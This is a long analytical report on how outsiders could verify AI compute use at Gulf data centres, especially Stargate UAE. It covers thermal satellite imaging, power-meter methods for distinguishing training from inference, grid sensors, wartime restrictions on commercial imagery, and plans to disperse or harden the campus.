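Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking AI chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. But they are writing about governments that can send inspectors or require chips to report their location. Someone observing the Gulf from outside sees mainly export licences and announced delivery plans, and even a confirmed delivery doesn't show whether the chips have been plugged in.

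That leaves night thermal images as the most promising evidence for Stargate UAE. SatVu's data is meant for skilled analysts who do their own processing, as Baker told Payload in *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. One image of warm chillers wouldn't rule out a cooling test. If the same chillers were warm on several nights over two or three months, that would point strongly to a working data centre, because load-bank tests don't normally last that long. If they were cold on all those nights, the building would almost certainly not be in regular use, provided the analyst had identified the right equipment. Ajman would make a useful comparison because Khazna built both sites and their openings were due in the same month.

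## Telling training from inference

Chillers that are warm night after night would show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is doing training or inference, because both can run on the same chips and give off heat in the same way. Their power use varies differently from second to second. Researchers have begun to use electricity meters to tell them apart by that difference, but someone watching a Gulf campus from outside does not have those meter readings.

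### How the two jobs draw power

Synchronous training, the usual method for large models, divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. The chips draw high power while they process their shares, then less power while they exchange results so that they can all make the same update to the model. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, a cycle takes about a second, computing fills 55 to 80 per cent of it, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

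No chip can start the next training cycle until the slowest one has finished, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded this on a small scale at a US government laboratory in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They measured the power of Nvidia H100 servers every tenth of a second while fine-tuning a language model and training an image generator. In both jobs, the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, up to 16 servers with 64 chips in total.

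Inference serves many unrelated requests. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), chips doing inference shift rapidly between reading a prompt, which takes a lot of power, generating the answer, which takes less, and sitting idle. Each server makes these shifts at its own times, so most of them cancel out. Suppose 10,000 servers use 10 kilowatts each, or 100 MW together, and the power of each one fluctuates by 3 kilowatts:

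- In step: 10,000 × 3 kilowatts = 30 MW
- Independently: √10,000 × 3 kilowatts = 0.3 MW

The changes that remain in inference are mostly slow. They follow the daily and weekly habits of users, as Mughees and colleagues describe.

Training also has larger but rarer swings. When the chips pause to save a copy of the model, for example, a facility's draw can fall within seconds from nearly full power to 20–25 per cent of it. Meta reported "instant fluctuations" of "tens of megawatts" while training Llama 3.1 405B (quoted by Scher and Thiergart). The run used 16,000 H100s, which need roughly 25 MW including other equipment and cooling. A 30 per cent drop would be only 7 or 8 MW, so Meta was probably describing moments when nearly the whole cluster stopped or started.

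### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter on a facility's power supply could detect the one-second rhythm. In their scenario, an outside party uses its own meter to check an operator's declaration that a site runs inference. They had no recordings from a large facility, so they simulated the power, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and a new model of their own for inference. In each simulated five-minute recording, 90 per cent of the peak AI load came from either one large training run or inference. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest in both cases.

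The rhythm of a real training run drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every cycle for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for following sounds in passive sonar. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
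2. For each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical level in that piece.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that stays on the strongest frequencies, subtracting a penalty for each jump between frequencies.
4. Divide the total by the number of pieces and compare the result with a threshold.

The calculation behind the last two steps is:

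score = (strength along the path − penalty × total size of the jumps) ÷ number of pieces

A training run scores highly even when its rhythm drifts, because the path can follow the drift. Inference fluctuates too, but no single frequency stays strong for long. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which was set so that only 1 per cent of recordings without the large training run would exceed it.

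At that setting, the tracker detected every training run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift, but only 59 per cent at a drift of 0.1 cycles per second and 23 per cent at 0.4.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a site that only ran inference would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues add up the evidence from successive recordings before raising an alarm. With that rule, they had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

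The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. With averaging over a full second, it fell to 32 per cent, because each reading then covers about one whole cycle, so the high and low parts average out and every reading is nearly the same.

The researchers also tested ways to conceal training. The most effective one needed 93 per cent more computing in small-scale training, yet the meter still detected 87 per cent of runs concealed this way within a day.

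*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) describes a probe that recorded the power of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models that were not in its training data. These are real measurements, which Kimpson and colleagues lack, but the method requires access to the inside of a server. It also detects different features, because a single chip has no others to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues measured one Nvidia A100, the training rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4 per cent.

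In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham examine how much computing of any type a power record allows for. An agreement that permitted small training runs would need that figure as well, because the rhythm of the power draw alone doesn't show how large a run is. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy only weakly limits how much computing a deceptive operator could do.

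### What the simulations leave open

The 96 per cent figure measures how well the tracker separates two simulations. Ko and Zhu's training model is based on published data, and they found that its output resembled public power traces, but nobody has checked the inference model against recordings. The simulated inference load does fluctuate more than the load from a large group of independent servers should, so in that respect the test was harder than it needed to be.

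Better data is scarce. In a question-and-answer record from NASPI (2026), a forum for engineers who work with grid sensors, participants said that very few public power recordings came from data centres rather than test equipment. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware.

The tracker looks for a regular rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers, all more elaborate than the tracker, on five simulated loads that were not training, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Each classifier labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. Inference in large batches, such as running a finished model through thousands of test questions,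 might cause the same mistake. A verifier could compile a list of each site's harmless rhythms, but only with access to the site.

Some owners will also smooth their power use for reasons unrelated to verification. Repeated swings can disturb the grid and stress the shafts of nearby generators. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) describes a proposal by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to limit repeated swings to 10 MW within any five seconds. The American utility Southern Company already applies a 10 MW limit to fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026). A 100 MW training run that swings by 30 MW would exceed the proposed Texas limit by a factor of three. Its owner might add batteries to even out the load, and a meter at the edge of the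 site would then record a much weaker rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips instead, which requires the site operator's agreement.

### What a satellite would record

The meter requires two readings a second, or 172,800 a day. A satellite that passes once a day takes one. Even the 20 daily passes that SatVu eventually wants would provide only one reading for every 8,640 required.

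| Instrument | Time between readings | Fast enough for a one-second rhythm? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip | 0.1 microseconds | Yes |
| Meter specified by Kimpson and colleagues | Half a second or less | Yes |
| Fast grid sensor | About 1/30 of a second | Yes |
| Ordinary grid control-room data | 1 to 5 seconds | No |
| HotSat-2 thermal image | About 12 hours | No |
| Landsat thermal image | 16 days | No |

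Continuous thermal imaging of the campus would not detect the rhythm either, because the cooling system averages it out. A 30 MW drop that lasts a third of a second reduces the heat from the chips by about 10 megajoules. If the building's cooling loop holds 500 tonnes of water, that changes the water's temperature by about 0.005 °C, which is too little to have a visible effect on the chillers.

Slower changes in power use might be more useful. Inference should fall when users are asleep, while a training run can stay near full power for weeks. An analyst could compare thermal images from different hours and look for a site that never slows down. In the Gulf, though, the chillers work harder in the afternoon whatever the servers are doing, and it is hard to estimate megawatts from a thermal image. Even a steady load would be only weak evidence of training. The UAE-US AI Campus is meant to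 serve users in several time zones, so demand wouldn't fall everywhere at once, and operators can fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent.

### Sensors elsewhere on the grid

The rhythm of a training job's power draw carries onto the grid, so a sensor elsewhere on the grid might in theory detect it. A 30 per cent swing in a 100 MW training job changes the load by about 30 MW. The UAE's demand averages roughly 20 GW, so the swing is 0.15 per cent of average demand, or 0.09 per cent of last August's peak.

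Grid frequency is the most tempting thing to measure. It is nearly the same across a connected grid, and anyone can record it from an ordinary wall socket. In the UAE it is 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and it dips slightly whenever demand exceeds supply. How far it dips depends on the energy stored in the spinning generators. Suppose they store 80,000 megajoules, which is four seconds of output for a 20 GW system. A load that swings 15 MW above and below its average once a second then changes the frequency by about:

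50 Hz × 15 MW ÷ (2 × 80,000 megajoules × 2π × 1 per second) = 0.0007 Hz

The international standard for fast grid sensors allows an error of 0.005 Hz, seven times as much. An analyst might extract a perfectly steady rhythm by averaging many hours of data, but the rhythm of training drifts, and other loads and generators constantly change the grid frequency.

Measurements close to a data centre are more encouraging. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) describes a data centre rated at 100 MW in Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia. In July 2025, power on a nearby transmission line was swinging by 10 to 15 MW about once every 2.5 seconds. Another line had just failed, so the swings at first suggested an unstable grid. Records from the data centre's connection showed that its load had been cycling in the same way before the failure.

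A utility with fast sensors can detect this kind of rhythm at a real site, but the swing didn't travel far. At the next large substation it split among several lines and transformers, and the four generators of the nearest power station, a 700 MW plant, showed no significant response. A sensor on the other side of the country would therefore have little chance of detecting it.

The same study shows how hard a rhythm is to interpret. Over about a year, the data centre moved between several patterns:

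- From June to September 2024, the main rhythm was 0.7 cycles per second, which the researchers never saw again.
- The most common rhythm over the whole period was 0.2 cycles per second.
- The rhythm of 0.4 cycles per second appeared almost a year after the site was connected.

Mishra and colleagues don't identify the work behind any of these patterns. Cheerla cites the rhythm of 0.4 cycles per second in a discussion of AI training. Training is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The A100's own power management can produce a similar rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, although it should shrink relative to a training signal when thousands of chips run together. The site's most common rhythm was too slow for their tracker, which starts at 0.3 cycles per second, though the tracker might detect a faster overtone of it.

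The type of sensor also matters. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, explain that phasor measurement units, sensors that report the state of the grid 30 or more times a second, work well for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 cycles per second. Most training cycles fall in that range. The sensors can misreport faster oscillations. In October 2024 one recorded a swing of 25 MW at 7.5 cycles per second from a Texas cryptocurrency mine, but a faster recorder at the same site showed that the swing was 50 MW at about 23 cycles per second. The mine was not doing AI work, so the case also shows that an oscillating data centre is not necessarily a training site.

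An oscillation can travel a long way under unusual conditions. Every large grid has natural frequencies, and a load that oscillates at one of them can cause much larger swings. In 2019 a fault at a power plant caused a 200 MW oscillation in Florida, which produced 50 MW swings in New England, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). The Florida oscillation was far stronger than the 30 MW one in the Abu Dhabi example, and an outsider could not count on a training run matching a natural frequency of the Gulf grid.

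If one training job ran across several campuses, their power might rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index that measures how much of the fluctuation at several substations follows one common pattern. When every pair of sites has the same correlation, the index is:

index = (1 + (number of sites − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of sites

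The measure is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. The method could matter in the UAE if the later phases of the campus go to different locations. So far the researchers have tried it only on a grid simulator with three data centres. It uses one reading a second and looks for shared episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, so it can't follow the one-second cycle in Ko and Zhu's model.

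No one appears to have published a case, in the Gulf or elsewhere, of a sensor beyond a data centre's own grid connection identifying a training run. Cheerla's catalogue of 19 field observations of large computing loads contains none. Abu Dhabi's grid company could look for a regular pattern in the power drawn at the campus's own substation, but an outsider would need the company's data to do so.

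A sudden disconnection is much easier to detect from a distance. On 22 July 2026 a line fault in Virginia caused data centres to move about 3,800 MW to backup power, and the frequency of the eastern US grid rose to 60.092 Hz. If a campus using 1 GW suddenly dropped off the UAE grid, the frequency would initially rise at about 0.3 Hz per second under the assumptions above, and a recorder at any wall socket would detect the change. That would be good evidence that a large load had been running, but not of what it was used for.

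### Indirect clues

Without a suitable sensor, an analyst has to rely on how the site is built and what its owners and customers have disclosed.

The network inside the campus is one clue. Training needs fast links between chips so that they can share results, whereas separate inference requests don't need to be linked, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Heavy data links between buildings would suggest that the owner wants to train one model across them. Satellite images might show the trenches during construction, but trenches also carry power and water, and nobody can judge the capacity of a cable from above. A lack of links wouldn't rule out training, because one building may be enough for a training run.

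The type of chip only sometimes helps an analyst tell training from inference. A delivery of Nvidia's main data-centre chips isn't evidence of either. Qualcomm, which talked to G42 in 2025 about joining the campus, markets its AI200 chips for inference. A building full of AI200s would be good evidence of inference, but the analyst would have to learn about them from a contract or a delivery record.

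Export licences mainly establish who can buy how many chips. The public details of G42's 2025 licence do not restrict the chips to either training or inference. Rental contracts, such as Nebius's preliminary agreement at Oxagon, do not show which use is planned either, because a cloud company's customers can train or run models on rented chips. A contract that names a particular service is more informative.

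The strongest indirect evidence of inference is a service that people can use. OpenAI's local service in the UAE and Humain's AMD-based capacity in Saudi Arabia both show that inference runs in the region. Outsiders can partly check such claims by timing the network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia takes at least 110 milliseconds, while a server in Abu Dhabi can answer a local user in a few. But a local relay can also answer quickly when the model runs abroad, and a fast reply does not show which building it came from.

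The public statements about Stargate UAE also mostly point to inference. But evidence of inference at a site doesn't rule out training there, and owners have little reason to announce a training run before the model is ready.

### When training consists largely of inference

Even with a perfect meter, it would be increasingly hard to define which work counts as training. Developers now improve finished language models through reinforcement learning. As *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model repeatedly generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the chips then update the model. Generating the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training.

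Generation also takes up most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, on 32 Nvidia H800 chips, generation took about 70 per cent of each step and updating the model took 21 to 23 per cent. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts generation at 70 to 80 per cent of the time in typical jobs.

During training, chips running inference can even draw more power than the chips updating the model, the reverse of what an observer would expect. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, a family of language models, the chips generating answers used about 600 watts each. The chips updating the model used only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent much of their time waiting for answers. A meter for the whole facility would therefore mostly measure power used for inference.

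The cycles are also longer. In one test in *CTRL* (2026), the median answer from a model in reasoning mode was 8,519 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Generating an answer of that length at 50 tokens a second takes nearly three minutes, while Kimpson and colleagues' tracker looks for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The updates may still have a fast rhythm of their own, but it would be present only part of the time. *CTRL* also describes a system that generates answers and updates the model on the same chips at the same time, which leaves no clear boundary between the two phases.

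A simpler way to mix the two jobs is to serve users in one building and train in another. Training is then easier to detect with the meter. In the simulations, the tracker still found the main training run when it made up only a fifth of the AI load. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only synchronous training with a regular cycle, so their results don't apply to reinforcement learning that is mostly generation.

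*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules. Models can now achieve more by using more computing to answer each question, so a limit on training alone would miss part of what makes them capable. The two kinds of work may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. A government that declared a campus "for inference only" would therefore need to say whether that includes generating answers to train the next model. If it does, most of the campus's power could go into reinforcement learning without making the declaration false.

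## Working when images are delayed or withheld

Counting chillers requires a recent, sharp image. In 2026 the main American suppliers restricted sales of such images of the Gulf because of the war that began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf states.

### How the restrictions grew

Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day (Columbia Journalism Review, *Blind Spots*, 2026). Customers can usually get its images a few hours after capture (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). In March and April, Planet cut off that supply in three steps.

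| Date | Restriction | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay on new images | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| 9 March | 14-day delay | The same, plus Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding, back to 9 March | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones |

The first step excluded Iran, according to Planet's message to clients, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The date of the second step comes from Aaj TV's *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (2026), though CJR's date is two days later.

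Planet did not say whether the US government had asked for the first two steps. In April it told customers that the government had asked all satellite image providers to voluntarily withhold images of the area. Planet expected to withhold them until the conflict ended, but would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

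Vantor, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. That is hard to reconcile with a request to all providers, unless the request reached Vantor later. Vantor's own wartime controls can limit who may order new images or buy old ones. They can cover places where American and allied forces operate and places that adversaries are "actively targeting". A campus that Iran has threatened by name could fall into the second group.

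### Where the restrictions stand in December 2026

On 5 July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images. Two days later, the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. In September, Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026) described American commercial images as withheld since April and did not mention a restoration. Yet Reuters has distributed a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so at least some customers were getting recent images of the Gulf.

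The clearest evidence from the trade is Apollo Mapping's notice of 6 October, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. The American reseller told clients that for six months there had been zones for which it could not deliver high-resolution images, but that these had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased.

Later reports sound more severe but give less detail. Citing The New York Times, Abdel-Ghani (2026) wrote on 12 November in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the restrictions had spread over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The Times item was an opinion video by the researcher Ollie Ballinger, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). Ballinger spoke of a blackout "for much of this year", so it is unclear how much of it remained in November. Euronews'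 *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported around the start of December that American companies were limiting access.

The restrictions therefore probably still apply, but to a smaller area than in April. None of the companies has published a map of that area, so outsiders don't know whether it includes Stargate UAE. An analyst can find out by asking several suppliers for a quote on an image of the site.

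### The missing images of Stargate UAE

Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE had only one high-resolution image, which was a year old when Epoch AI updated the entry in November 2026. The war may not explain the image's age.

Given the dates, that explanation could account for only part of the gap. Planet's first delay came 110 days after the image, and its April decision did not cover pictures taken before 9 March. Vantor's controls can extend to older pictures. Before the war, Vantor limited images of the Gaza region and of American and allied bases, as CJR and Arana reported, but nobody has reported a limit on this site from that time. So during those 110 days, almost a third of the year between the image and the update, Epoch AI could presumably have bought a newer image.

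Epoch AI gives no reason for the gap. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason, since an image of the whole campus would cost at most a few thousand dollars. Epoch AI may have planned to wait until the buildings were nearly finished and then found the images unavailable. If so, the restrictions would explain the later part of the gap, but this is a guess.

The restrictions also don't explain why the entry has no newer information about expansion. If the eight remaining buildings have sites the size of Ajman's, they would cover about 8,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, which should easily show whether contractors have cleared the land. No reported restriction on Sentinel-2 covers Abu Dhabi.

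### What the substitutes can show

An analyst without American images can still follow most of the construction. The hard part is seeing the equipment.

| Source | Known limits in 2026 | What it can show at a Gulf campus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 24-hour delay over part of the Gulf of Oman | Cleared land, roads, new roofs |
| Sentinel-1, radar | Same delay | New structures and severe damage, even at night |
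| Landsat, thermal | None reported | Strong heat over a large area |
| Airbus and other non-American optical | Policies unclear, but some sales continued | Chillers, generators, substations |
| Chinese commercial | US sanctions on three companies | The same, if the image is genuine |
| HotSat, thermal | SatVu still publishes some Gulf images | Which chillers are warm |
| Company photographs | The owner chooses what to release | Equipment seen from the ground |

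In May the United States asked the European Union to delay images from the Sentinel satellites, and in July the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay. The delay covers a smaller area than some reports suggested. The annex to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) marks out a stretch of open sea whose nearest corner is more than 500 kilometres east of Abu Dhabi. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) described the area as the Gulf, which would include Abu Dhabi.

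Two weeks later, the Official Journal of the European Union published a one-line correction, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), which declared the decision's publication null and void without giving a reason. The correction withdraws the published text but may leave the delay in place.

A day's delay matters a great deal to someone tracking ships, but it makes no practical difference to someone watching a building that takes 18 months to finish. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images typically came out within three hours, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. The more serious risk is that the EU could widen the affected area or lengthen the delay. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported an earlier case in which the public apparently lost access to Sentinel-2 images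 altogether.

Radar is most useful if the campus comes under attack. The research group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, so a badly damaged data hall might show up even if every optical supplier withheld its images. Sentinel-1's resolution is too coarse to identify individual chillers.

For observing chillers, Airbus is probably the best substitute, since its archive includes images at 30-centimetre resolution. New Lines Magazine bought Airbus images for an investigation into strikes on Tehran, and CJR reported that a single image costs in the low hundreds of dollars. Airbus would not tell CJR whether it limits images of the region. Apollo resells both Airbus and Vantor images, and its notice did not name the suppliers affected, so Airbus may not sell every image. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reports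 that European suppliers also lack some of the near-real-time services of the larger American companies, but monitoring construction rarely requires them.

Chinese images carry a legal risk for some buyers. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had also published pictures of American military activity. Americans generally cannot do business with these companies, though researchers in other countries may face fewer restrictions.

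Company photographs and other pictures from interested parties are useful if an analyst can check them. The Washington Post did this in May, after Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite images of damaged American bases. Its reporters identified the locations shown in 128 of the images and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 pictures, as Kelevitch describes. They also laid the Iranian images over the most recent high-resolution Planet images they had. The coarser Sentinel-2 pictures could confirm the larger changes, and the older Planet images showed whether the buildings and roads were in the right places.

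The Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment. In older Planet images, it also found ten damaged structures that were missing from the Iranian images. The Iranian images were apparently genuine, but they did not show all the damage.

The same method would work for a photograph of finished chillers at Stargate UAE. An analyst could match the building's outline to the November 2025 image and check whether a current Sentinel-2 picture shows a complete roof. If both checks pass, the chillers in the photograph are probably real. The photograph still would not show whether the other side of the building was finished, because the owner chose the angle.

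Local witnesses are a poor replacement for satellite images. Gulf authorities have detained dozens of people while suppressing images of Iranian drone attacks, according to CJR. Few residents will want to photograph a threatened site, and outsiders should not encourage them to.

### Who lost the means to check

States with their own imaging satellites lost little. The US government can still use its own satellites and is also the American image companies' largest customer. China and Russia have satellites too. CJR recounts that several news organisations have reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and that Iran acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024.

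The Emirati company Space42 has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and the three newest entered full operation in June. Kelevitch points out that a Finnish company, Iceye, helped make them, so the UAE still depends on foreign technology. But the UAE decides where the satellites point, and the US government can't switch them off. Outsiders can use their images to check an Emirati campus only if the UAE shares them.

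Saudi Arabia has much less satellite imaging capacity. Kelevitch lists two dedicated observation satellites from 2018 and notes that the kingdom's commercial space company has nothing comparable in orbit. In August the kingdom signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both operate imaging satellites. Turkey's sharpest optical satellite has a resolution of 0.7 metres, so a chiller measuring 2.5 by 12 metres is about four pixels wide and 17 long. An analyst might be able to count the chillers, but probably not the small fans on top of them.

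A state that relies on American suppliers can lose access to satellite images for political reasons. In 2025, during a pause in aid, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images that the American government had bought. Germany has since bought dedicated satellite capacity and a European-hosted data service, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026). This protects Germany from competing with other customers for images, but the supplier is part of an American company, so a request from the US government could presumably still affect the service.

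Journalists and researchers have the fewest alternatives because they have to buy whatever imagery is on sale, while a state can build its own satellites over several years. The war therefore widened the gap between what governments know about the Gulf campuses and what the public can confirm. For example, a government may know whether the chillers at Stargate UAE are in place, but outsiders would have trouble checking its claim if it announced the answer.

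### Safety against transparency

The case for the restrictions is that fresh images can help an enemy aim. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images against allied personnel and civilians. Iran had already struck several Gulf countries, and new images could also show it whether an attack had worked and what was left to hit.

Critics reply that the restrictions hurt the public more than they hurt Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American supplier, and Iran has other sources. Journalists had used commercial images to show that the United States had probably struck a girls' school in Minab, though President Trump had denied it. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that even a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts as events developed, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images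 from the Iran War* (2026), an article reprinted by GIJN.

Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for delaying images, but not indefinitely. He told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem, and guessed that the government wanted to avoid more embarrassing pictures. The government has not explained its reasons in enough detail to test that guess.

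Lair's argument works well for ships and aircraft, which move, but a two-week-old picture is as good as a new one for aiming at a data centre. That also weakens the case for withholding images of Stargate UAE, because Iran had already shown the site in a video and Epoch AI has published a satellite view of it. A new picture would add information about the condition of the buildings, including damage from any attack.

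A delay of a few weeks would keep Iran from assessing damage quickly but would barely hinder an observer tracking construction. An indefinite hold does much more harm because anyone who relies on the withheld images can't check whether the owners' announcements are true. For this kind of site, Planet's 14-day rule struck a far better balance than the policy that replaced it.

### Requests and orders

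Since 1992, every American operator of commercial imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licences let the government order an operator to withhold images for national security, a power called shutter control. Such an order applies to a satellite company and not to a newspaper, so it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press, as CJR explains.

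The government has never formally used this power. When it wanted to control images of Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought them. KeepTrack reports that a defence mapping agency paid more than $1.9 million for exclusive rights to pictures from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with a resolution of one metre. Controlling images this way would be much harder today because many more satellites are in orbit, under several countries' laws.

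American law has also limited the detail of satellite images rather than their timing. For many years, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment restricted the resolution of American-licensed images of Israel, according to New Space Economy (2026). Under a similar limit in the Gulf, an analyst could still follow construction but might not be able to count the cooling equipment.

A 2020 rule change narrowed the government's powers. Restrictions must now cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary", and the new rules reflect the fact that foreign satellites can often provide much the same images. An indefinite hold over the entire Gulf would be hard to defend under these rules.

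Planet said it was withholding the images voluntarily, and it could legally have refused the government's request. In practice, refusing is difficult for a company that depends on government contracts. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50 per cent last year, CJR reported. Ballinger argues that any pressure from the government, as the satellite companies' largest customer, carries great weight.

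The difference affects anyone planning around the restrictions. An order would have to meet the 2020 limits, and a company could challenge one that exceeded them. The April request had no published boundary or end date, and each company could decide how to apply it.

Congress may now make the arrangement more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the image companies, especially those that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il.

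## Splitting, hardening or burying the campus

Image suppliers withheld images of the Gulf to protect places that Iran might attack. The UAE is now considering whether to protect the AI campus by spreading most of it over many sites, strengthening the buildings or putting some of them underground. Each choice would affect what outsiders can observe.

### The attacks of March 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The Uptime Institute described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas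 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

AWS already splits each of its regions into at least three physically separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes put two of the three UAE zones offline for more than a day, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

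The lasting damage was greater. According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS said in mid-September that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones, but was still working on the other two. In March AWS had mentioned damage to only one facility in Bahrain. Either that statement understated the damage or more damage followed.

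On 3 April, Iran threatened to attack Stargate UAE if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination plants. The Next Web called this the first time Iran had singled out a particular installation, but that may be wrong. Iran had also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) dates that analysis to March and describes the targets as facilities.

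Iran also said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, which Dubai's media office denied the same day. A new high-resolution image might have shown whether the strike happened, but Planet Labs was already delaying its images.

### What Reuters reported in September

Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the attacks started, according to a report of 11 September carried by The Straits Times. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. The first phase, the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster, should continue at its present site with some added protection.

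The sources described several kinds of protection:

- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling systems
- underground construction for some facilities
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. That reply doesn't contradict the sources, because work on the first phase can go ahead as planned while officials reconsider the other 4 GW.

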